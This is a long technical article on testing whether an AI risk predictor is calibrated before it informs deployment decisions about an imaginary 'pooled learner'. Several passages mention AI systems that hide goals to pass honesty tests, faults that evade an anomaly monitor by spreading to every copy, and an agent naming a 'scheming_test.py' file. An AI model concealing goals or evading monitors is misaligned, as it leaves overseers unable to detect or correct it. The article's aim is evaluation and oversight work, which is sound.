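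Bengio and colleagues recommend leaving a margin for approximation error when comparing an answer with a threshold. If the predictor's answers may be half a percentage point away from the posterior, a team with a 1% limit should deploy only if the answer is below 0.5%, so the 0.8% in row 38 is too high. This margin covers only the computing gap.

### Rare questions that carry many decisions

These guarantees concern shares of queries, weighted by how often people ask them. Bengio and colleagues point out that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when an experiment tests new conditions.

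Suppose the predictor answers a million queries in a year, most of them routine guardrail checks, and is badly overconfident on 100 of them, or one in 10,000. Overconfidence is more likely where data are thin, and all 12 pooled-learner questions could be among those 100 without changing the overall rate. If the bad answers were scattered at random, the chance that they included any of the 12 would be only about 0.12%. The 12 questions make up 0.0012% of the queries but 30% of the decisions in the register.

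One query can also support several decisions. The team might ask once whether safety training survives a merge, get an answer of 97%, and quote that figure when it skips a test, drops human review and decides to deploy. To catch this, each row of the register should list any earlier answers the decision relied on.

As a partial remedy, the design requires training to give some minimum weight to questions about whether releasing an answer would cause a specified harm, however rarely people ask them. This might narrow the computing gap on row 38, which resembles such a question. It would probably help less with row 23, which is about how well a filter works. Extra training on a question also can't supply evidence that is missing from the data.

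### Old mechanisms in a new system

Learning about the future from the past requires assuming that something stays the same. Bengio and colleagues assume this of causal mechanisms, the rules by which causes and chance determine what happens. They require that every future event the predictor may be asked about follow exactly the same mechanism as some past event, on the grounds that causal laws don't change over time.

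At the level of physics, the pooled learner easily meets the requirement, because its chips will obey the same laws as today's. But to make a forecast from those laws, the predictor would have to work out how thousands of copies change each other over months, which would take far more computing than is realistically available.

A useful forecast needs a simpler rule, but the predictor may not have enough evidence to pin that rule down. Suppose each nightly merge multiplies the share of faulty copies by a fixed number, g. The same rule governs one merge today and 30 merges next year, so the requirement is met again. Now suppose 1% of copies start with a fault. A single merge changes the share to 0.9% if g is 0.9, or 1.1% if g is 1.1. The experiments in the predictor's data are too small and noisy to distinguish these results. After 30 nights, however, the share is 0.04% in the first case and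 17% in the second. A predictor can therefore reuse the right mechanism and still be far off, because the past cases it learned from depended little on the exact value of g. Bengio and colleagues allow for this when they write that more data may change beliefs about which mechanism is correct.

The simple rule may also stop working altogether, as it did for the loan-default models in the previous section when lenders changed their behaviour. A deeper mechanism that included the lenders' incentives presumably stayed the same, but the models didn't represent it. So even if a team agrees that causal laws are constant, it still has to ask which rule the forecast relies on and whether the new system changes that rule.

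### How language models do on unfamiliar questions

The evidence here comes from language models and other neural networks, and the basic result is older than the current models. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that Ovadia and colleagues showed a model's calibration gets worse when its data change, even where it keeps some of its accuracy. A team that checks only how often the predictor is right could miss the worse calibration.

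Difficulty has a similar effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. These errors can cancel out in an average. If a predictor were 5 points underconfident on the 28 familiar questions and about 12 points overconfident on the 12 pooled-learner ones, its average confidence across the register would almost match its accuracy.

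Calibration also varies by subject, and the pattern differs between models. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on geopolitics and politics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger calibration errors on entertainment and technology. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance and overconfident mainly about events they thought likely. This is more encouraging for the team, because most of its critical answers are below 10%, but the forecasts in that study were about politics and economics, where the models had plenty of precedents.

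Correcting a predictor based on its errors on familiar questions can make calibration worse on other questions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested several standard corrections of this kind on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved after August 2025. They made calibration worse, though a new method proposed in the same paper still worked. The best method on familiar data may not be the best elsewhere. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one variant did well on data like those used to fit it but did worse than the model's raw probabilities on a different kind of mathematics.

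Training a model to be calibrated seems to work better than correcting it afterwards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes rewarding a model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers, which improved its calibration even on subjects it wasn't trained on. *CALIBER* (2026) reports gains on science and trivia questions after training on mathematics, though the models' confidence still didn't match their accuracy. These results give some reason to think a predictor trained for calibration from the start would do better than today's models on new subjects.

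Changing a model's settings can make an earlier calibration result unreliable, even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested methods that return a set of possible answers, with the size of the set tuned so that it usually contains the right one. On one of four datasets, the sets contained the right answer 90% of the time when the settings were the same during tuning and final use. When the tuning used a different numerical precision or level of randomness, this fell to 64% on average and 51% in the worst case. On another dataset, the average hardly changed. The team should therefore record the predictor's version and settings in each row and treat a calibration result as applying only to those settings.

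Most of these studies used models weaker than the best available in late 2026, and their "unfamiliar" questions usually came from another benchmark or a later date. Questions about a kind of AI system that nobody has built are even less familiar. The studies are good evidence that calibration on familiar questions doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar ones, but the team can't use them to work out how large its own error is.

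### Why averaging leaves the bias

A team that doubts an answer will naturally ask again, several times, and take the average. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are mostly bias or mostly variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors in this way:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far a model's average answer to a question is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. Averaging n independent answers reduces the variance to 1/n of a single answer's, but leaves the bias unchanged because every answer shares it.

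In the first section, ten wordings of one question gave answers between 3% and 8% when the correct figure was about 20%. If such answers average 5% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the bias is 15 points, and the expected squared error of one answer is 225 + 2.6. Averaging ten answers reduces this to 225 + 0.26, so the typical error falls only from 15.1 points to 15.0.

Hägele and colleagues checked this on a set of hard science questions. They drew 320 answers to each question from the model o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to group size, as the formula implies, and the bias didn't change.

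Their main finding is more favorable to averaging. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions, collecting at least 30 answers to most questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. If a predictor behaved like this, the team could remove much of its error on hard questions by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers.

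This probably doesn't carry over well to the pooled learner. Measuring bias requires a known right answer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, and for the pooled learner there isn't one yet, so the team can see how much the answers scatter but not how far their average is from the truth. A predictor like Scientist AI would give the same quick answer every time, so all of that answer's error would be bias. Its slower answers could vary, because the Explainer may sample different statements on each run, but averaging several runs would remove only the error due to that variation.

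Their bias is also not quite the same as a systematic error across a region. A model could be consistently too high on one question and too low on the next, and over 12 decisions those errors would partly cancel. The study doesn't measure whether the biases have the same direction. They are more likely to when the evidence gap causes them, because one mistaken weight affects many answers.

### Marking the suspect rows

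A test in Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives reason to doubt that software can reliably flag unfamiliar questions. The test used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the coin was moved, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let agents hand control to a mentor when something seemed unfamiliar. Two established methods of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. Simpler rules did better, but the best one worked only because running to the wrong place does no damage in this game.

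An ideal predictor would account for both possibilities (coin or wall), so it should do better than this agent. But a detector can miss a small change in what matters, so for now the team should do some of the checking by hand. It can ask four questions about each row.

**Are there few past cases?** The team counts the past cases of the same kind with a known outcome. As a rough rule, they mark the row if the number of cases multiplied by the threshold failure rate is less than about three. An unmarked row therefore needs at least 60 cases for a 5% threshold and 300 for a 1% threshold. With fewer cases, a record of no failures could easily be luck.

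**Has a mechanism changed?** To check the requirement about shared mechanisms, someone writes down the rule that the forecast relies on and names a past case that followed it. They mark the row if nobody can name such a case or if the new system changes a step in the rule.

**Does the evidence come from one kind of source?** Ten papers by people who build pooled systems may all overlook the same problem. Scientist AI's data would record who made each claim, where and when, so the team could more easily check for this. With a language model, the team has to ask for the evidence and look up the sources itself, because the model's account of its reasons may be wrong.

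**Does the answer change with the wording?** The team asks the question in about ten ways, including its opposite, and marks the question's row if the answers fall on both sides of the threshold. Bengio and colleagues suggest similar tests with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. The team should also vary who seems to have proposed an answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models gave up to 26% more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as a user's.

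A biased predictor can give very consistent answers, so consistency is only weak evidence that an answer is right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports this pattern in several models that had to describe how likely events were. An answer that shifts is still a reason to doubt the prediction.

A changed mechanism alone makes a row suspect, because it casts doubt on all the past cases, however many there are. Otherwise, two marks make a row suspect, and one puts it on a watch list. These cut-offs are judgement calls, and a team with more time for testing could set them lower. Suppose the imaginary team gets these results for its 12 pooled-learner decisions.

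| No. | Question asked | Few past cases | Changed mechanism | One kind of source | Shifts with wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Will a small prototype run for a month without a serious fault? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Suspect |
| 14 | Will the old privacy test catch as many leaks as before? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Suspect |
| 17 | Would the test find a goal that was absent before pooling? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspect |
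| 20 | Will any serious fault show up within 30 days, so that older copies can go? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Suspect |
| 23 | Will the filter stop at least 99% of planted bad lessons? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Suspect |
| 26 | Will the existing monitor flag faulty copies? | No | Yes | No | No | Suspect |
| 28 | Will test results from 1,000 copies hold for 100,000? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Suspect |
| 31 | Will an unreviewed merge cause a serious fault within three months? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Suspect |
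| 33 | Will the nightly merge finish within six hours? | No | No | No | No | Clear |
| 35 | Will the encryption between copies resist known attacks? | No | No | No | No | Clear |
| 37 | Will outside reviewers finish within eight weeks? | Yes | No | No | No | Watch |
| 38 | Will it cause serious harm within a year of release? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspect |

Nine of the 12 rows are suspect. Rows 33 and 35 mention a pooled learner, but they depend on network speeds and encryption, which the predictor's data cover well. Row 26 is the easiest to miss because the monitor has a long and good record. But the monitor works by flagging copies that behave differently from the rest, so a fault that has spread to every copy won't stand out.

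The team should run the same checks on the 28 familiar rows, since a "minor update" can change a mechanism too. It can then use the marks to decide which rows to test first, starting with those it will soon be unable to undo. Row 20 should be tested early. If the team deletes the older copies after 30 days and a fault takes 60 days to appear, the team will be unable to reverse row 31 by the time it sees the fault.

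It also helps to group the suspect rows by what they depend on. Rows 9, 17, 20, 31 and 38 all depend largely on whether faults fade or spread when copies merge, so the predictor's answers to them are likely to be right or wrong together. The team could test this directly by planting a harmless fault in ten of 1,000 isolated copies and merging them for 30 nights. Under the two theories above, it should end up with no faulty copies or perhaps one if faults fade, and about 170 if they spread. Row 28 would remain suspect, because it asks whether the result would hold for 100,000 copies.

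## Testing calibration with held-out questions that resolve

Nine of the 12 pooled-learner rows in the imaginary team's register are suspect, but a suspect answer can still be right. To find out, the team can ask the predictor *held-out resolvable questions*, which are questions whose answers the predictor has not seen and which an agreed test will settle. If the predictor gives 70 of them a 10% chance and 14 resolve yes, its estimates for that kind of question are probably too low.

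### Running the test

The team works through six steps for each region.

1. Write the questions. For rows 17 and 31, the team lists small, safe experiments on whether faults spread when copies merge, varying the number of copies, the number of merges and the type of fault. It then draws from the list at random, so that it also runs experiments that the predictor would dismiss.
2. Fix the resolution rule. "Will the fault spread?" is too vague. "After 30 merges, will more than 20 of the 1,000 copies fail the privacy test?" will do, as long as the rule also names who runs the test and what happens if a run crashes.
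3. Seal the answers. The people who run the experiments keep the results where neither the predictor nor its users can read them. They also publish a hash of the results file (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file), so that nobody can adjust a result after seeing the forecasts. Questions about future events need no sealing.
4. Record the forecasts. The predictor gets the same settings and the same sort of context as it gets for real decisions. The team records refusals too, because a predictor that declines the hardest questions will look better than it is.
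5. Score the forecasts against what happened, region by region.
6. Decide, using a rule that someone wrote down before step 4. For example, the team might treat a region as faulty if at least 12 of 70 events with a stated chance of 10% happen. It would then stop relying on answers in that region until it had corrected them.

A question is no longer held out once developers have used it to adjust the predictor, so the team needs a steady supply of new questions.

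Mistakes in step 2 matter most for rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) mentions an error rate of 1–5% when software looked up the outcomes. Suppose 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", and the events happen 1% of the time. Of 1,000 questions, about 10 should be recorded as "yes", but about 30 will be, so a perfectly calibrated predictor will seem off by a factor of three. The team can remove nearly all of this error by checking the 30 recorded as "yes" by hand.

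### Where to get questions

The team has four main sources.

| Source | Wait for an answer | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future events | Days to years | Few resemble the team's questions | A general check without leaked answers |
| Unpublished experiments on new AI systems | Hours to months | Each one costs money and computing | Suspect regions |
| Finished research, later than the training data | None | Answers may leak; failures often go unpublished | A cheap first look at many regions |
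| Models trained only on older text | None, once someone has trained the model | The model is not the team's predictor | Long-range questions |

Future events are the cleanest source of held-out questions, because their answers don't exist yet and so can't leak. The best-known live benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, has AI systems forecast statistics such as share prices, as well as the outcomes of events on prediction markets. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an early update from the institute, reported an error score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

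Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024. The institute acknowledges this limitation and plans to collect new ones this autumn. The objection is fair, but there is other evidence of rapid progress. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. In September, an AI won the platform's seasonal tournament for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

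This record is still weak evidence about pooled learners. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters are given the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters tested had scored worse than the price and none had clearly beaten it. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to what other people think, but it has no market to follow on questions about pooled learners.

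AI may also be unusually hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although the same methods work well elsewhere. One explanation is that AI capabilities rise together, so these misses amount to one large correlated failure. The essay also reports that when the institute tested conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Most rows in the team's register are conditional on something the team might do.

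### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Experiments can involve exactly the kind of system the team is worried about, and researchers have begun to test how well language models predict their results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, asking for improvements half the time and for changes that would make the program worse the other half. Five leading models then predicted the new score for each of 269 changes. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variance in the results (an R² of 0.49). The worst, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time, with an R² of 0.13.

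Accuracy differed greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on a task with tables of data and 0.02 on identifying leaves, so a team that had tested it only on tables would not have known how poorly it did on leaves.

All five models also underestimated large changes. When a score improved by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do this, because it can't know in advance which changes will have extreme results. Checking calibration requires comparing forecasts with the average outcomes that followed them. The slope of outcome against forecast is R² divided by the slope of forecast against outcome that Bansal and colleagues report, or 0.49/0.61, which is about 0.8. So when Opus 5.5 predicted an extra standard deviation of improvement, the score improved by only about 0.8 more on average, which means its forecasts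 were if anything too bold. The team should group its questions by forecast, not by outcome.

Records of earlier experiments help a model predict new ones, but they can mislead when the setting changes. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,653 experiments in nine settings. When a model could read records from the same setting, the average correlation between its ranking of new experiments and the true ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. But in one of those settings, the average error in the predicted numbers grew even though the ranking improved. Such predictions would be fine for choosing the best of several plans, but not for comparing a number with a threshold.

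Wang and colleagues also describe a simple statistical method that predicted a new version of an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) would help, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But the new setting already used that type of optimiser, and the change made the trained model worse. The language model without any records predicted this result almost exactly.

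The closest study for finished research is Wen, Si and colleagues' *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They collected 1,585 pairs of competing ideas from papers, with at least one idea in each pair published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and asked models which idea had worked better. Models did no better than guessing until the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers, which raised its accuracy to 77%. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained model was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority view of five experts.

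Accuracy was 63.6% on 35 ideas from unpublished projects. That sample is too small to show whether the drop from 77% was due to chance. But published research is probably easier to predict in at least one way, because people tend to publish methods that work. A predictor that had learned this could be well calibrated on papers but too optimistic about the team's own experiments, most of which will never be published.

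None of these three studies tests whether stated probabilities are calibrated, because the models predicted scores, rankings or winners. The team can copy the designs but should ask the model for a probability with each prediction.

### Models that have never read about the present

Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1914 and ask it thousands of questions about the following century, including some about technologies that nobody had yet built. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI with no knowledge of modern events as the ideal way to test long-range forecasts, which would otherwise take decades to check.

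Existing models of this kind are not ready for this use. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes *GPT-1914*, which was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914 but is small and writes less coherently than its sources. It is also hard to prove that a model's training data contains no modern text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text. Failure to answer them is reassuring only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff.

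Another check on a model's training cutoff measures how improbable accounts of later years are under the model. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, found that this improbability rose for models trained on old texts whether or not their data stopped in 1840. A rise is therefore poor evidence that the cutoff held.

A team that trains its predictor from scratch could train a smaller version on data up to, say, 2019, and ask it about the AI systems of the 2020s. This would show whether the training method produces sensible probabilities about unfamiliar systems. It would be weaker evidence about the full predictor, which has more data and may make different mistakes.

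### How answers leak

*Leakage* occurs when information about the answer improperly reaches the predictor before it makes its forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that a model absorbed in training and information that leaks through the material it reads when it answers.

Both kinds are easy to miss. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. The search engine had ranked the old pages using later knowledge. A model may also have learned about events after its stated training cutoff, so Paleka and colleagues recommend using questions that resolved at least a few months after the cutoff or, more safely, after the model's release. In the team's own experiments,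 a file name can reveal what is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py".

The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so any answer known before then must be no. Similarly, suppose the team asks whether a fault will appear within 90 days but scores its questions on day 40. Only the questions where a fault has already appeared will have answers, and all of them will be yes. The team should include a question only if it would know the answer by the scoring date, whether yes or no.

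Even partial leakage can greatly improve a score. Suppose an honest forecast for an event is 20%, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. If a hint moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the squared error falls to 0.16. Closing half the gap removes three-quarters of the error. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this rule in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and show that leakage helps most where the honest forecast would have been furthest off. Leakage therefore does the most to hide faults in the areas the team most needs to test.

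They confirmed this by training two copies of a model on documents about 988 questions. The two sets of documents were the same, except that only one contained the outcomes. With 64 such documents per question, this leakage reduced the average squared error by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

People usually look for leakage by comparing scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still scored significantly better on the older questions, simply because models know more about the world near their cutoff than about later events.

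A better check is to look for a sudden change in accuracy at the model's cutoff, since accuracy should decline gradually if the model hasn't seen the answers. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen them. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff and no significant leakage in five other models. The tests could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05, so they don't rule out leakage in those five.

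The team can also examine the predictor's reasons. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a forecast's explanation into separate claims and checks when each became known. It also reports that telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. For sealed experiments, a simpler check is to add 20 yes-or-no questions whose answers come from a random number generator, and to store those answers in the same file as the experiments' results. A predictor that gets 15 or more right has probably seen the file, since the chance of doing this by luck is about 2%.

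### Scoring a region

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. The score is *proper*, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

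Easy questions can give even an unskilled forecaster a low Brier score. If 5% of the events asked about in a region happen, someone who answers 5% every time scores 0.0475 without reading the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with this kind of forecast. *TasteVal* (2026) makes a similar comparison for 1,173 AI experiments, using simple forecasts that repeat either the last experiment score or the best one so far.

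For a group of questions with the same stated probability p, of which a share q come true, the Brier score equals

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second part, the penalty for miscalibration, is tiny for rare events. If the predictor says 1% and the truth is 2%, the penalty is 0.0001, even though the risk is double what the team thinks. For decisions that depend on a low probability threshold, the team should therefore compare the stated probabilities with the actual frequencies directly.

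A test has to check calibration separately for each kind of question. Suppose the predictor gives 10% to each of 1,000 questions. For 950 of them, 10% is right, and 95 resolve yes. The other 50 are about new kinds of system, and 30% of them, or 15, resolve yes. Overall, 11% of the questions resolve yes, so the predictor looks close to calibrated even though its probability for the questions about new systems is a third of what it should be.

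| Questions | Number | Stated chance | Came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 950 | 10% | 95 (10%) | 0.090 |
| Novel | 50 | 10% | 15 (30%) | 0.250 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 110 (11%) | 0.098 |

The overall rate of 11% looks consistent with forecasts of 10%. If the predictor were perfectly calibrated, 110 or more of the 1,000 events would happen about 16% of the time. Raising the forecasts on the novel questions to the correct 30% would improve the overall Brier score only from 0.098 to 0.096. But if 10% were right for the 50 novel questions, 15 or more of them would come true only about once in 13,500 times.

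The stated probabilities in a region will usually differ, so the team can add them up to get the expected number of events. Suppose it has 40 questions at 2%, 20 at 10% and 10 at 30%. The expected number is 0.8 + 2 + 3 = 5.8 events. A question with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance. The total variance is 4.7, so the standard deviation is about 2.2. If 11 events happen, that is 2.4 standard deviations above the expected number. The team should also check the 2% group separately, because answers that are too low there could be offset by answers that are too high elsewhere.

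A perfectly calibrated forecaster can be less useful than one who looks worse calibrated, as an example from Paleka and colleagues shows. Before a conclave of 100 cardinals, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster looks less well calibrated but is clearly more useful, and has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). The first kind of forecaster is good enough for a safety team that only needs to know whether an average risk is acceptable, but a team choosing between plans needs the second kind.

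### How many questions are enough

Suppose the predictor says p and the team wants to notice if the true rate is a higher figure, q. A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when p is right and an 80% chance of noticing when the rate is q. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of independent questions needed is roughly

n = [(1.64√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]².

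| Stated chance | True rate to detect | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | about 20 |
| 10% | 20% | about 70 |
| 1% | 2% | about 790 |
| 0.8% | 1.2% | about 3,500 |

(The first figure comes from an exact calculation, because the formula is too rough for so few questions. At 70 questions, the rule of 12 or more events gives a false alarm 4% of the time and catches a true rate of 20% about 77% of the time.)

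Large errors can be found with few questions. If the predictor gives 3% to things that happen 20% of the time, as in the example for row 17, the team could find this out with about 20 small experiments. Small errors in small probabilities take far more questions to detect. Row 38 depends on telling 0.8% from 1.2%, which would take about 3,500 independent questions about serious harm from pooled learners, and no team will have that many.

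A team can reduce the number of questions it needs by testing the steps that lead to the harm. Suppose the predictor gives a 20% chance that a serious fault develops, a 20% chance that the monitor then misses it, and a 20% chance that a missed fault causes serious harm. The risk of serious harm is then 0.8%. If one of the three figures should be 40%, the risk doubles to 1.6%. The team could detect that error with about 29 questions for each step, or 87 in all, whereas a direct test of 0.8% against 1.6% would need about 990. It has to test the monitor on systems that have developed a fault, since the 20% applies only to them. With 29 questions per step, the team could still miss smaller errors. If all three figures should be 30%, the risk is 2.7%, but detecting each error would take about 110 questions.

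The team should report which faults each test could have detected. Finding no fault in 20 questions is weaker evidence than finding none in 800, and a test that would usually miss a doubling of the risk can't rule one out. Even large tournaments leave a lot of uncertainty. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, AI systems trailed Metaculus's professional forecasters by 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024, but the 95% interval ran from 18.8 points behind to 1 point ahead.

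### Questions about the same system

These numbers assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one pooled learner are not, because a single unexpected fault could change the answer to all of them. If each system has k questions and the correlation between their outcomes is c, then n questions are worth about

n / [1 + (k − 1)c]

independent ones. With 50 questions about 5 systems, 10 for each, and a correlation of 0.3, this is 50/3.7, or about 14.

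If the 50 novel questions carried only as much information as 14 independent ones, the evidence from them would be considerably weaker. A 30% rate in 14 questions is about 4 events. If the true rate were 10%, 4 or more events would happen about once in 23 times, compared with once in 13,500 for 15 or more in 50 independent questions.

Adding more questions about the same 5 systems hardly helps. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 5/0.3, or about 17, independent questions. To get the equivalent of 70, the team needs at least 21 systems, and 26 if it asks ten questions about each. So it should usually spend its money on building more small systems and ask fewer questions about each one.

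Outside events can link questions in the same way. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A forecaster could have looked brilliant or terrible on those questions depending on which winner it assumed. They recommend testing over several separate periods.

### Many regions and repeated looks

If the team tests 20 regions at the 5% level and the predictor is sound in all of them, it still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dominus allowed for this when comparing ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with the market price, because otherwise about 26 would have seemed to beat it by luck.

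The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of regions. With 20 regions, the team then needs about 140 questions in each to tell 20% from a stated 10%, or 2,800 in all. The team can use fewer questions by testing each region with 70 and retesting any that fail with 140 new ones. If every region is sound, this takes about 1,540 questions on average. Until the team finishes the retest, it should treat a failed region as faulty, since a short delay will usually do less harm than a bad release.

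Looking at the results early also causes false alarms. If the team tests at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%. If it tests after every question and never stops, it will eventually get one even from a perfectly calibrated predictor.

The team can check the results as often as it likes by keeping a running score. Suppose the predictor says 10% and the team suspects the true rate is 20%. The score starts at 1. The team doubles it each time an event happens (20%/10%), multiplies it by 0.89 each time one doesn't (80%/90%), and declares a fault if it ever reaches 20. If 10% is right, the expected score after each question is the same as before it, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 is 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is 20%, the score reaches 20 after 70 to 80 independent questions on average,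 so the team loses very little by being free to stop early.

### Questions that nobody can settle safely

The question in row 17 is whether a test would find a hidden goal, and the team can answer it by running the test. But the team wants to know whether the pooled learner has one, and a system that hides its goals well might pass every test. Releasing the learner and waiting to see would answer that question only by allowing the harm. The team therefore has to rely on *proxies*, which are easier questions used in place of the real one.

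Bowkis and colleagues explain why this is a serious limit. They imagine training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn the seemingly related task of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But the AI learns only how models behave in those tests, so the proxy is "no better than your alignment evaluations". Checking whether its skill carries over would require scoring it on the real task, which nobody can do. Their argument is about training, but it also applies to audits. If dishonest models usually pass honesty tests, a predictor could be perfectly calibrated on the results of 100 such tests and still be far too optimistic about honesty.

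The best reply builds on a suggestion in the same paper. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing on proxies where somebody knows the truth, such as tasks that experts can check but other people can't, and finished research that the AI hasn't seen. The team could extend this by asking another group to build 60 small pooled learners and secretly train a hidden goal into half of them. The predictor would get the same kind of evidence about each system as it gets for real decisions, and estimate the chance of a hidden goal. This avoids the problem of unreliable honesty tests, because the other group knows which systems have the goal. The reply is also stronger for a predictor than for an agent, because a predictor without goals has no reason to do worse on unchecked questions.

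It doesn't fully answer the argument, though. Planted goals may be easier to detect than goals that develop by themselves, particularly in systems much more capable than the small ones. The experiment also can't show how common hidden goals are, because the other group chose to plant them in half of the systems.

The predictor's answer depends on both how it weighs the evidence and the probability it assigned to a hidden goal beforehand. Suppose the experiment confirms that a set of test results favours "no hidden goal" by 20 to 1. If the probability of a hidden goal was 5% before the tests, it is now about 0.3%. If it was 20%, it is now about 1.2%. A team that deploys only when the probability is below 1% would deploy in the first case but not the second, and the experiment can't show which starting probability is right.

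The team could examine small pooled learners in which nobody planted a goal, but it would count only the goals it found, so the true rate could be higher. It should therefore mark the 20 to 1 as tested and the starting chance as assumed. A reviewer could then work out that deployment is within the limit only if the starting chance was below about 17%, and ask why anyone should believe it was.

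## Cross-checking against sources whose errors are independent

The starting chance of a hidden goal is one of several figures that the team can't test with held-out questions but can still compare with other answers. The easiest comparison is to ask the predictor several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent with the rules of probability, which requires no second source.

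### Do the predictor's own answers agree?

In row 17, the predictor gave a 3% chance that a test would find a hidden goal after pooling. Suppose the team also asks, in separate queries, how likely merging is to spread faults, and how likely the test is to find a goal if faults spread and if they don't. If the predictor answers with the figures used earlier (22%, 20% and 2%), they imply a chance of about 6%. The 3% and the 6% can't both be right, so the team has found an error without running an experiment.

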